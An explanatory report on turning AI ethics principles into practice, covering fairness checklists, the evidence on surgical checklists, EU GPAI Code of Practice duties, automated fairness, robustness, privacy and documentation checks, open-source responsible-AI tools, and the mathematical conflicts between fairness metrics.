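At most of the companies, fairness work depended on a few committed individuals who noticed problems by chance. One participant described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel" because the process had no set point for raising concerns. Others worried that speaking up would damage their careers. They thought a checklist could make raising concerns part of the job. One participant pointed out that their company used to release products that disabled people couldn't use, but it then introduced accessibility checks, and "now they definitely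 block shipping".

The participants wanted a checklist that:

- fits moments when the team already pauses, such as a design review
- can be adapted to each product
- comes with templates, examples and advice on methods
- has the support of senior managers and counts towards the goals by which they judge a team

Madaio and colleagues arranged their checklist by stage of development. ALTAI is arranged by principle, which makes it easy to see whether a principle is missing but harder to know which questions to answer at a given stage.

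Participants also described how a checklist can become a formality when people believe that completing it guarantees fairness. One had seen this happen with security: "I could just check things off, and then I'm good!" Numerical targets would be easy to game, and product managers have an incentive to look as if they have done the right thing. The final checklist contains no thresholds, and teams have to define their own fairness criteria and scrutinize their plans for potential harms.

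This makes gaming harder, but it also means that no product can clearly fail, which was the Linux Foundation's difficulty with its principles. Participants also wanted fairness to count in performance measures, which would usually mean using numbers again. A reasonable compromise is for the team to set its own threshold in advance. The checklist can then include the factual question of whether the product met the threshold, while the team still has to defend the threshold it chose.

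The hardest items to fit into existing work were consulting a wide range of affected people and monitoring fairness after launch. Madaio and colleagues give the example of a designer of predictive policing software who asks the police for feedback, because they are the users, but never speaks to the communities the police patrol. Even teams that consulted such communities weren't sure how to weigh their views against those of paying customers.

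A good checklist can also pass on knowledge. The *AI Fairness Checklist* warns that people belong to overlapping groups. A team that checks results by race and by age separately may miss a problem that affects only older people of one race.

The study recruited participants through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so they were probably more interested in fairness than most. They described how they expected a checklist to work, but the researchers had not yet tested whether it made any product fairer. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examined how practitioners might adapt the checklist, because general-purpose resources often lack the detail a particular team needs.

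Recent interviews suggest that the underlying problem remains. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on interviews with 26 practitioners, describes fairness checks as inconsistent and often improvised. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) reports on interviews with people at large technology companies who build recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show. All of them spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. Someone with four hours a week for all fairness work is unlikely to complete a checklist that takes two days.

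### The comparison with surgery

Advocates of ethics checklists often point to medicine. DrivenData acknowledges that an article by Mike Loukides, Hilary Mason and DJ Patil heavily influenced deon. According to Madaio and colleagues, the checklist by Loukides and his co-authors drew on the surgeon Atul Gawande's work on medical checklists.

The most famous medical checklist is the World Health Organization's 19-item list for surgery, which includes steps such as confirming the patient's identity and counting sponges. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before the list was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight cities. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have had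 other causes, such as staff working more carefully because they knew researchers were watching.

A much larger test came from Ontario, Canada, which from July 2010 made hospitals publicly report how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could be due to chance. Complications hardly changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. The results are compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving in the 2009 study.

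Yet Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Few people found that figure convincing. The Hospitalist summarized an editorial by Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health under the heading *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, where staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations and the odds of death fell only among those patients. The researchers warn that differences between the patients probably also contributed, since staff may skip the list in a desperate emergency. Ontario also required no formal team training before public reporting began, whereas most earlier studies with large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive training or used a much longer list.

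Later evidence is more encouraging. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in Norway with a "stepped wedge" design, in which groups start using the checklist at different times and those still waiting serve as a comparison. According to slides by Haugen (2018), complications fell from 19.9% to 12.4%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) reviewed three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but González Mariño rated confidence in them as "critically low", partly because of how they combined the studies. The surgical checklist probably helps when teams use it properly, though the evidence is weaker than the checklist's reputation suggests.

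Surgical checklists have two advantages that AI ethics checklists often lack. Experts agree on most of the steps, such as confirming the patient's identity. Hospitals also count deaths and complications, so researchers could tell that Ontario's programme, which would have looked successful from its near-perfect compliance alone, had brought no clear benefit.

A few parts of AI ethics meet both conditions. Engineers know how to keep an earlier version of a model ready and can time how long it takes to restore. The invented chatbot company can filter email addresses and count how many still get through. The bank can count its loan model's outcomes, because it knows whom it refused and who repaid, but people disagree about which outcome would be fair. There are no agreed steps for addressing a recommender system's effect on democracy and no agreed measure of it. The harm may also appear years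 later, with many other possible causes.

Madaio and colleagues therefore think that structural engineering is a better model than surgery. Engineers designing a building use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody can list in advance. This use of checklists fits AI ethics well, but there is little research on whether it works. Buildings last for decades and each one is different, so researchers can't easily compare results before and after introducing a checklist, the way they can with operations.

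### Checklists tied to law

The recommender-system developers interviewed for *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* had trouble communicating with their companies' fairness teams but overwhelmingly described their dealings with legal teams as clear and productive. A checklist may therefore get more attention when it is tied to a legal duty than when it is tied to an ethical principle. A legal duty also means that an outside reader can ask for evidence, as auditors do under management-system standards.

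The EU now has such duties for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Under the documentation chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), companies that sign the code commit to keeping records for regulators and for developers who build products with the model and have their own legal duties. The purpose is similar to that of a model card, since product developers can't easily meet those duties if the section on the model's limits is empty.

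Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies can show compliance in other ways. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission is to begin enforcing them a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A regulator can therefore investigate beyond the completed forms, which Ontario's reporting system did not do.

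The code also contains duties for developers of the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm on a large scale. In October 2026 the EU published a detailed checklist for one of these duties, in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Measure 8.1 of the code requires a company to define and assign four responsibilities:

- **risk oversight**, or supervising how the company manages risk
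- **risk ownership**, or managing the risks themselves
- **risk support and monitoring**, or helping the risk owners and keeping track of their work
- **risk assurance**, or checking for the company's leadership that the arrangements are adequate

The company has to describe this division of responsibilities in its safety framework. The report's recommendations come from a legal analysis of the code and from practice in other safety-critical industries.

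This duty suits a checklist better than most ethical principles do, because whether a company has assigned someone to own a risk is a factual question. Assigning an owner also addresses the complaint of Madaio's "squeaky wheel" that nobody was supposed to speak up. But a company could name a risk owner who is too busy to do the job or too junior to delay a launch. Measure 8.2 therefore requires enough staff, money, information and computing power for the people with these responsibilities, and Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. Culture is much harder for a regulator to verify from documents than a budget is. The report offers priorities for all three measures but a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification.

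## What software can check automatically

An automated check is a test that software runs and scores without a person judging each case. Once a team has set one up, repeating it takes very little effort, so the team can run it after every change to a model or continuously while customers use the product.

### The parts of a check

A check has an input, a metric, a threshold and an action to take if the check fails. *Monitoring model bias*, part of the software company Red Hat's manual for its AI platform, gives an example similar to the invented bank's loan model.

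| Part | In Red Hat's example |
|---|---|
| Input | The model's last 5,000 predictions of whether an applicant will default, with each applicant's gender |
| Metric | Statistical parity difference: the share of favourable predictions among applicants who don't identify as male, minus the share among those who do |
| Threshold | Any value from −0.1 to 0.1 passes |
| Action on failure | The software marks the result as outside the bounds |

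The result is −0.003, so applicants who don't identify as male got a favourable prediction about 0.3 percentage points less often than those who do. The model passes the check, and Red Hat concludes that it is fair in this respect.

The software does the arithmetic, but a person chooses everything else, including which groups to compare. Red Hat sets a generous threshold, calling any gap within 0.1 (10 percentage points) "reasonably fair" and suggesting that other factors, such as sample size, may explain it. Suppose a model gives a favourable result to 70% of 2,500 men and 61% of 2,500 women. The nine-point gap passes, although chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 2.6 points only one time in 20. The same model might also pass on one fairness metric and fail on another.

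Nobody can edit a check on Red Hat's platform after creating it, but a team can still widen the threshold by copying the check, changing the threshold in the copy and permanently deleting the original. The copy starts without the original's history, so an outsider would need a separate record of the first threshold to notice the change.

In this example, a failed check changes a value on a screen but doesn't stop anything. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how engineers build responsible-AI principles into working products. Some of the designs it describes do much more. One releases a model only if all the required evidence is present and satisfies the rules. Another can withdraw a model already in use. A third applies stricter checks to riskier models. Blocking a model also has drawbacks. A bank that switches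 off its loan model, for example, has to go back to human decisions, which may be slower and no fairer.

### Before training, before release and in live use

The earliest checks run on data. Nirujan and colleagues describe one tool that measures how unevenly a dataset represents different categories and how easily someone could identify the people in it. Another tool searches a database for links between a characteristic such as race and an outcome such as loan approval. These checks can keep a team from training a model on bad data, but they cannot show how the finished model will behave.

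Checks on a trained model can show that, at least for the test cases. Most of the methods below run at this stage, when a team can still hold back a release.

Checks during live use detect problems that appear later. They often test for drift, a change in the incoming data compared with the training data. If 30% of the applicants in the bank's training data were under 30 and a new student branch raises the share among new applicants to 55%, software can detect the change by comparing the two distributions. Drift is a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault, because the model may still work well for students. Nirujan and colleagues also report that different measures of drift detect different kinds of deterioration, so a team has to choose one that suits its product.

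Red Hat's *Monitoring data science models* (2025) gives five seconds as the default interval for recalculating live metrics, but a metric based on the last 5,000 predictions can still take days to react. Suppose the bank scores 500 applicants a day, half of them women, and a faulty update lowers the approval rate for women by 20 percentage points. The last 5,000 predictions cover ten days, so the measured gap grows by only two points a day and takes five days to reach the ten-point threshold. By then the model has refused about 250 women it would previously have approved. A smaller batch would reveal the fault sooner but cause more false alarms.

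### Four methods and what a pass proves

To test **robustness**, software alters a model's inputs and measures how far its accuracy falls. Suppose a tumour-detection model classifies 950 of 1,000 scans correctly. The software then changes each scan too slightly for a radiologist to notice, either by adding random noise or by choosing the changes deliberately. A simple deliberate attack calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. If the model now classifies only 600 scans correctly, its accuracy has fallen from 95% to 60% under this attack.

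IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* describes free software for such attacks. The software also covers tampering with training data, copying a model by querying it, and attacks on the privacy of the training data.

A pass shows only that the model withstood the changes tested, on the scans tested. A hospital would prefer to know the model's accuracy under the worst possible change of a given size, but an attack gives only an upper limit on that accuracy. If one attack leaves 60% of the answers correct, a stronger one might leave 20%. The problems the hospital meets in practice may also differ from those tested. For example, a model that copes with noise may still fail when the hospital buys a new scanner.

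A common test for **privacy** measures whether an outsider can tell that a record was in the training data. If all the records came from an HIV clinic, knowing that someone's record was among them reveals a diagnosis. The test works because models are often more confident about records they were trained on. A tester takes 1,000 records that were in the training data and 1,000 similar records that were not, and guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's confidence is above a certain level. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time. If the tester is right 52% of the time, the model reveals little about the average patient.

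But the average can hide a serious leak. Suppose an attacker can identify 20 of the 1,000 training records with certainty, because those patients have unusual conditions, and guesses at random about the rest. The attacker will be right about 20 + 490 + 500 = 1,010 times out of 2,000, or 50.5%. That would pass almost any threshold based on the average, even though 20 patients would have lost their privacy. It is better to measure how many training records an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging almost no other records.

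Developers can also get a mathematical guarantee, called differential privacy, by adding random noise during training. Including one person's record can then multiply the probability of any result by at most *e*^ε, apart from a small allowance called δ. When ε is 0.1, the limit is about 1.1, so an outsider learns very little about whether the person took part. When ε is 8, the limit is almost 3,000, which guarantees little. A statement that a model "uses differential privacy" is therefore hard to interpret without the values of ε and δ. Neither the test nor the guarantee shows that the patients agreed to the use of their records.

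For **explainability**, a common method is feature attribution, which divides a model's score among its inputs. Suppose the bank's average applicant scores 50. For one applicant, knowing only her income would raise the expected score to 60, knowing only her missed payments would lower it to 40, and knowing both gives her actual score of 45. Income adds 10 points if the software adds it first and 5 if it adds it second, for an average of 7.5. Missed payments subtract 10 or 15, for an average of 12.5. Together, these averages account for the 5 points by which she scored below average. SHAP, a widely used method, applies the same idea to models with many inputs. Microsoft's free toolkit InterpretML explains opaque models and can also build models simple enough to read directly.

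Software can confirm that every decision has an attribution, that the parts add up to the score, and that a tiny change in the input doesn't produce a completely different explanation. It cannot check whether the explanation is a good reason for the decision. Subtracting 12.5 points for missed payments may be sensible, but doing so for a postcode could be ethnic discrimination, and someone has to know the area to recognise it. Passing these checks also doesn't show that the applicant understands the explanation or can act on it.

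**Documentation** is the easiest of the four to check. Software compares the files in a release with a list of required fields and licences, and can fail the release if anything is missing. The Model Openness Tool makes a similar comparison to place a model in one of three classes of openness.

A pass proves that the files are there. A model card might pass even if it has empty sections or describes last year's version of the model. Software can catch the outdated card if the card contains a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes whenever the model's file does. Nirujan and colleagues describe systems that combine fingerprints of the data, code, settings and model, so that an auditor can detect a later change to any of them. If nothing has changed, the auditor knows that the bank is using the approved model, but not whether it should have been approved.

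### The April 2026 table of tools

Engineers rarely need to write such checks from scratch. In September 2020, three IBM toolkits, for fairness, explainability and robustness, joined the Linux Foundation's AI branch (LF AI, 2020). LF AI & Data (2026) lists all three in an April 2026 table that matches free tools to the nine dimensions of its Responsible Generative AI Framework (RGAF). In the table, "I" means a tool helps people implement a dimension, and "E" means it helps them evaluate or audit a system.

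Of the 32 tools in the table, 14 only evaluate, 11 only help with implementation and seven do both. Presidio, for example, helps with implementation by removing personal details from text, but a team that installs it still doesn't know how many details it misses. Privacy Meter, an evaluation tool, measures how much a model reveals about its training data but doesn't reduce it.

AI Fairness 360, IBM's fairness toolkit, measures gaps between groups and can also correct for them, for instance by giving past cases different weights before training. Suppose a bank approved 40 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women. The toolkit can count each approved woman as 1.5 people and each approved man as 0.75, so both groups have 30 approvals. It adjusts the refusals in the same way, to 20 for each group. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to learn a link between gender and approval, but it could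 still learn one through other information, such as a person's job, so the team has to test the finished model as well. Fairlearn, another free toolkit, also combines measurements with corrections.

Six broad tools received 35 of the 79 marks given to these 32 tools. TrustyAI received eight, the AI Safety Evaluation Environment seven, Project Moonshot six, TrustLLM five and DecodingTrust four. COMPL-AI, which tests language models against the EU AI Act, received five. Twelve tools received only one mark each.

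The 26 narrower tools give a better idea of where engineers have focused. Safety and control have the most tools, with eight that mainly attack models, block harmful output or steer a model's behaviour. Four mainly deal with fairness. Three can help with energy use. CodeCarbon estimates emissions, and the other two shrink models so that they need less computing power. None of the 26 is mainly about accountability or putting mistakes right.

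Automated tools also cover little of inclusion. LF AI & Data lists four accessibility testing tools separately from the table because they test user interfaces in general, not AI. They can detect a button that a blind person's screen reader cannot identify, but not whether a chatbot understands a regional dialect or whether poor families can afford to use it.

A mark also doesn't show how much of a dimension a tool covers, or how well. Some of the marks are debatable. For example, the tool Evidently is marked only for implementation, even though people use it to test and monitor models. LF AI & Data says it doesn't endorse the tools. The US Department of Defense says the same about the roughly 70 tools in its *RAI Tools List*, and expects to replace many of them with its own. Such lists are a good way to find software, but a team still has to check whether a tool works on its own product.

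### TrustyAI and the claim of full translation

TrustyAI is a free toolkit supported by Red Hat and IBM. It includes explanations, measures of fairness and drift, benchmarks for language models, and guardrails, which block or change unwanted text. The strongest claim that software can put a whole list of principles into practice is also made about TrustyAI. According to LF AI & Data's *Part 2* (2026), an April blog post, RGAF's dimensions and the available tools have a "precise, one-to-one correspondence".

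The details don't support a precise correspondence. The next sentence of the post limits the coverage to "the first seven dimensions", but the post then describes a tool for fairness, which is the eighth. The table from the same month gives TrustyAI eight marks. An earlier post, LF AI & Data's *Navigating the Generative AI Landscape Responsibly* (2025), matched TrustyAI with five dimensions. The toolkit may well have grown in between, but if the correspondence were precise, the two counts from the same month should match.

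Even where TrustyAI covers a dimension, the match is rarely one-to-one. A guardrail checks a user's prompt before it reaches the language model and checks the reply before it reaches the user. In the 2025 post, guardrails contribute to four of the five dimensions:

- **safety**, because they block harmful text
- **control**, because they limit what the system can do
- **accountability**, because they can log each intervention
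- **transparency**, because people can learn why a guardrail blocked a prompt

Using one mechanism for four purposes is efficient, but it covers only a small part of each. A log entry such as "blocked due to hateful content" helps an auditor reconstruct what happened. If the guardrail blocked a customer's harmless complaint, someone needs to read the complaint and correct the mistake, which is the "rectifiable" half of that dimension. The log entry explains the guardrail's behavior, not the chatbot's, and the 2025 post acknowledges that explaining generative AI's output is still an open area of research.

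Guardrails also depend on rules that people write. Red Hat's *Overview of model monitoring* describes detectors that flag content that breaks predefined rules, such as those on sensitive data or harmful language. Someone has to decide which data is sensitive, as the chatbot company did when it defined a "personal" email address.

The fairness monitor has a different limit, because it needs data on which group each person belongs to and which outcome is favourable. A loan model produces a clear outcome, and the bank may know the applicant's gender. A chatbot discussing mortgages might give women vaguer advice than men, but no single field in the data records how vague the advice is, so someone first has to devise a way to score it.

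Customers may lose an automated check for reasons unrelated to their model. Red Hat removed TrustyAI's bias detection from version 2.7 of its platform, and it was back by version 2.16. A bank that upgraded to a version without it would have had to monitor fairness another way or stop monitoring it.

TrustyAI is still useful because it lets a bank set up several checks in one place without buying a separate product for each. But eight marks out of nine don't show that the bank's system meets eight-ninths of the framework.

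### Tests paired with questions for people

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, developed the AI Verify testing framework and made its software open source in 2023. The framework covers 11 principles, but the original software tests only three of them: fairness, explainability and robustness. For all 11, a company also answers questions about its processes and provides evidence, such as a written policy. The framework does not set an ethical standard that systems must meet, so readers of its reports must decide whether the results are good enough.

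The AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the toolkit, released Project Moonshot for large language models in 2024. Moonshot combines benchmarks with red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad answers. All six of its marks in the LF AI & Data table are for evaluation, so it can reveal problems, but developers have to fix them. Companies can put its results beside their answers to AI Verify's process questions.

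Combining software tests with process questions helps because each provides information the other lacks. A fairness test might show that the bank's approval rate is four percentage points lower for women than for men. The process questions can reveal who decided that this gap was acceptable and how a refused applicant can appeal. The combination still has a weakness common to all self-assessments, because the software will calculate the gap correctly but cannot check whether anybody follows the written appeal policy.

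The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also separates technical tools, such as software for detecting bias, from procedural ones, such as guidelines and risk management methods. However, it counts documentation and certification as technical, so a "technical" tool may still depend on somebody's judgement.

### What teams log, and why they leave tools out

An auditor can't use the result of a check later if the team doesn't save it. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) studied 85 GitHub projects whose code or discussions showed some concern for responsible AI. It found 5,733 places in their code that called one of 20 responsible-AI libraries. Of these calls, 5,120 (89.3%) were for privacy and only 118 (2.1%) were for fairness.

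The imbalance may be smaller than it looks, because a project built around a privacy library may call it hundreds of times, whereas one call can be enough to calculate a fairness metric. The logs are more informative. Developers recorded ordinary technical information, such as model performance, but not group fairness measures, the privacy values ε and δ, or feature attributions. If a woman complains that a bank unfairly refused her a loan two months ago, such logs could show the model's overall accuracy but not whether it was treating women worse at the time.

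Even a bank that calculates fairness metrics may not keep them long enough to answer her complaint. Red Hat's 2025 manual recommends storing monitoring data for 15 days, so the bank would have to save the results elsewhere.

Companies may keep better records in private code. But Foalem and colleagues chose projects that had already shown some interest in responsible AI, so the average open-source project probably logs even less. Only 22 practitioners, 0.8% of those contacted, replied to their survey about what to log.

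Nirujan and colleagues found a similar imbalance in research. Accountability and the ability to audit a system were the most common concerns in the 44 studies they reviewed, followed by compliance. Software suits these concerns because it can produce logs, certificates and reports. Human oversight received less attention, and none of the studies dealt with sustainability. Their tally by stage of work has 34 entries for deployment, 30 for monitoring and only one for labelling data. If radiologists mislabel tumours in the training scans, a monitor that uses the same kind of labels may never reveal the error.

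The review covers published research, much of it on prototypes, so it doesn't show how common these mechanisms are in companies. Choosing the studies also took a lot of judgement. When two reviewers separately decided which full papers to include, their agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They settled the differences by discussion, but another team might have chosen a rather different set.

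Speed is not the main obstacle to live checks. One system in the review can detect drift within 18 seconds in a model that identifies fraudulent messages. The model meanwhile handles 2,300 requests a second and answers each in about 50 milliseconds. This is possible partly because the system runs the checks separately from the model, so users don't have to wait for them.

The extra work is a bigger problem. A study of 53,925 open-source projects, summarised by Nirujan and colleagues, found that developers use simple tools for tracking experiments far more often than tools for monitoring drift or validating a model after release. An experiment tracker helps a developer right away. A drift monitor may require new components and changes to working code, and its benefit may be preventing a later failure. It is also often unclear who should maintain a check, because the engineer who can install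 it may not know what a fair result looks like, and the lawyer who does may not be able to read the output.

Teams that do install monitors may stop paying attention to them. If a bank runs 200 checks every hour and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, its staff will get about 48 false alarms a day. The review describes practitioners who ignore or disable their monitors after too many alerts that don't tell them what to do. Raising the thresholds would reduce false alarms, but it would also hide some real problems.

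Some checks lack the information they need. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. In a hospital, if a model warns that a patient is in danger and doctors save the patient, the outcome makes a correct warning look like a mistake. One monitoring scheme for medical scans uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with the scan model's predictions. Clinical staff can then examine the disagreements. This provides faster feedback, but the language model may misread a report, so the hospital has to check the extracted diagnoses too.

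### Which principles software can check

Software can check whether an AI system meets a principle when the evidence is in the data, the files or the system's output, and people have already agreed on a metric and a threshold. The table sorts the main principles by how often both conditions hold.

| Principle | How far software can check it | What software can establish | What people have to judge |
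|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Mostly | Whether a second run gives a result within an agreed range | Whether the conclusion is right |
| Openness | Mostly | Whether the required files and licences are present | Whether the files are accurate and useful |
| Robustness and security | In part | How the system performs under chosen changes and attacks | Which threats are realistic |
| Privacy | In part | Whether known methods can extract personal data | Whether anyone should have collected the data |
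| Fairness | In part | How outcomes differ between recorded groups | Which differences are unjust |
| Explainability | In part | Whether an explanation exists and is stable | Whether it makes sense to the person affected |
| Inclusion | In part | Whether a web page works with a screen reader | Who still cannot use or afford the product |
| Environmental sustainability | In part | Roughly how much energy the system uses | Whether its benefits justify the energy |
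| Human oversight | Very little | How often reviewers overrule the system | Whether they have the time, knowledge and authority to do so |
| Accountability and remedy | Very little | Who approved a version and how long complaints wait | Whether anyone answers for the harm and puts it right |
| Acceptable purpose | Hardly at all | Whether a use is on a list of banned ones | Whether the system should exist |

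What software can check can change. For example, a fairness requirement becomes easier to check once a regulator specifies the groups, the metric and the largest acceptable gap, though people may still disagree with the regulator's choice. Better measurements alone would help much less with the last three rows, because most of the evidence for them is about how an organisation behaves.

Software can still collect some of that evidence. If the logs show that a loan officer spends four seconds on each application and accepts the model's recommendation 99.8% of the time, the review is very likely a formality. An officer who spends ten minutes and agrees 95% of the time is harder to assess, because the model may be good or the officer may be reluctant to contradict it. To find out, the bank could give the officer some applications without the model's recommendation and compare the officer's decisions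 with the model's. Someone would then have to read the cases where they differ.

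## Fairness: why one principle yields conflicting tests

Fairness appears in almost every published list of AI principles, but engineers test for it in many ways, and the same model can pass one test and fail another on the same data. Sometimes a better model would pass both tests, but often no model can, because the tests contradict each other.

Three common tests compare how a model treats two groups, A and B. For the invented bank's loan model, they require the following:

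- **Demographic parity**, also called statistical parity: the model approves the same share of each group. P(approved | A) = P(approved | B).
- **Equalised odds:** among people who would repay, the model approves the same share of each group, and the same holds among people who would not repay. P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B), and P(approved | would not repay, A) = P(approved | would not repay, B).
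- **Predictive parity:** among the people the model approves, the same share of each group would repay. P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B).

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given", so P(approved | A) is the probability that the model approves someone, given that they belong to group A.

Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan. In group A, 50 would repay it, and in group B, 20 would. In both groups, the model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

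| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Approved, and would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, but would not repay | 10 | 16 |
| All approvals | 50 | 32 |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 80% | 50% |

The model passes equalised odds but fails predictive parity (80% against 50%) and demographic parity (50 approvals against 32). The ratio of the two approval rates is 0.64, which also fails the US four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for hiring that says each group's selection rate should be at least 0.8 times the highest group's rate. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, point out that a ratio below 0.8 is only the first step in a US discrimination case. The employer can reply that its selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the claimant can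 still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative.

People with different interests will prefer different tests. Someone in group B who would repay has a good reason to support equalised odds, because they have the same 80% chance of a loan as someone in group A who would repay. The bank loses money on half its loans to group B, so it may care more about predictive parity, as may borrowers who end up with debts they can't pay. Community leaders in group B may look mainly at the 32 approvals, because fewer loans mean fewer homes and businesses. But if the bank gave group B 50 loans, as many as group A, at least 30 of them would go to people who would not repay.

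### Why the bank cannot pass every test

A short formula connects the quantities in these tests. For either group, let

- *p* be the base rate, the share of applicants who would repay
- TPR be the true positive rate, the share of those who would repay that the model approves
- FPR be the false positive rate, the share of those who would not repay that the model approves
- PPV be the positive predictive value, or precision, the share of approved applicants who would repay

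Out of *N* applicants, the model approves TPR × *p* × *N* people who would repay and FPR × (1 − *p*) × *N* who would not. Precision fixes the ratio of bad approvals to good ones at (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

FPR × (1 − *p*) / (TPR × *p*) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and therefore

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 20%, as in the example. If the bank raises group B's precision to 80% while still approving 80% of those who would repay, group B's false positive rate must fall to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. Group A's is still 20%, so the model no longer satisfies equalised odds. It also approves only 20 people in group B, which lowers the approval ratio from 0.64 to 0.40.

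The bank can't solve this by approving more good borrowers in group B. If it still approved 16 people who would not repay, it would need to approve 64 who would, and group B has only 20.

Chouldechova (2017) published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, during a dispute about COMPAS, software that estimates whether a US defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups, because the same share of people with it went on to reoffend. Both claims were correct, and the data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County showed that 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ between groups, a tool with equal precision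 for each cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. The formula allows an exception for a tool whose high-risk labels are never wrong, but no such tool exists.

Unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment. Suppose a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence, and 40% of the people in one group who will not reoffend get the label, compared with 20% in another group. By Chouldechova's calculation, defendants in the first group who will not reoffend will serve an average of (0.4 − 0.2) × 12 = 2.4 months longer than those in the second.

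Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people who get a score of 70%, 70% would repay, and so on for every score in each group.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who would repay get the same average score in both groups.
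- **Balance for the negative class:** people who would not repay get the same average score in both groups.

A model can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The loan example shows why. Let *x* be the average score of people who would not repay and *y* the average score of people who would. The two balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of people who would repay. So

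group A: 50*x* + 50*y* = 50

group B: 80*x* + 20*y* = 20

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. The bank could then give everyone the same score, which would satisfy all three conditions but would not help it predict who will repay.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds in a similar way. A group's approval rate is FPR + *p* × (TPR − FPR), or 20% + 60% × *p* in the example. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates can be equal only if their base rates are equal or the model approves good and bad borrowers equally often, which would make it useless.

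Kleinberg and colleagues note that these results hold for any method of scoring, including human judgement. A bank can still choose one test and build a model that passes it. The conflict also shrinks as base rates get closer. If 45 people in group B would repay instead of 20, equal precision would require a false positive rate of about 16% in group B against 20% in group A, and many people would accept that difference. More generally, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

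Mathematics can't determine which test to give up. Selbst and colleagues suggest considering how each error affects people. When software screens job applications, a wrong rejection ends someone's chance at the job, while a wrong acceptance only means an extra interview for the employer. In criminal justice, a wrong high-risk label can keep someone in jail. An employer might therefore try to equalise the rate of wrong rejections across groups, and a court the rate of wrong high-risk labels.

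### Why software cannot decide a European discrimination case

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that EU law deliberately does not prescribe which fairness test a bank should use. They expect most cases about AI to involve indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a legally protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with others in a similar situation. Their argument has five premises.

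**Courts choose the groups to compare from the facts of each case.** The European Court of Justice rejected figures showing that most part-time workers in Berlin were women, because the disputed rule applied to the whole of Germany. In another case, about a rule for Bavarian civil servants, it accepted figures for Bavaria alone. A court could treat an online lender's rule as affecting everyone who might see its advertisements, everyone who applies, or only applicants with a sufficient income, and each choice may give a different gap between groups.

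**There is no fixed threshold.** Judges ask whether a rule affects "considerably more" or "far more" women than men. The court has ruled that 80% or 87% of the people affected being women was enough, while one of its advisers thought 60% would probably be too few. A smaller gap may count if it has lasted for years. In the loan example, 68 of the 118 people refused (58%) belong to group B. A European court using this measure might therefore find the disparity too small, even in a model that clearly fails the US four-fifths rule.

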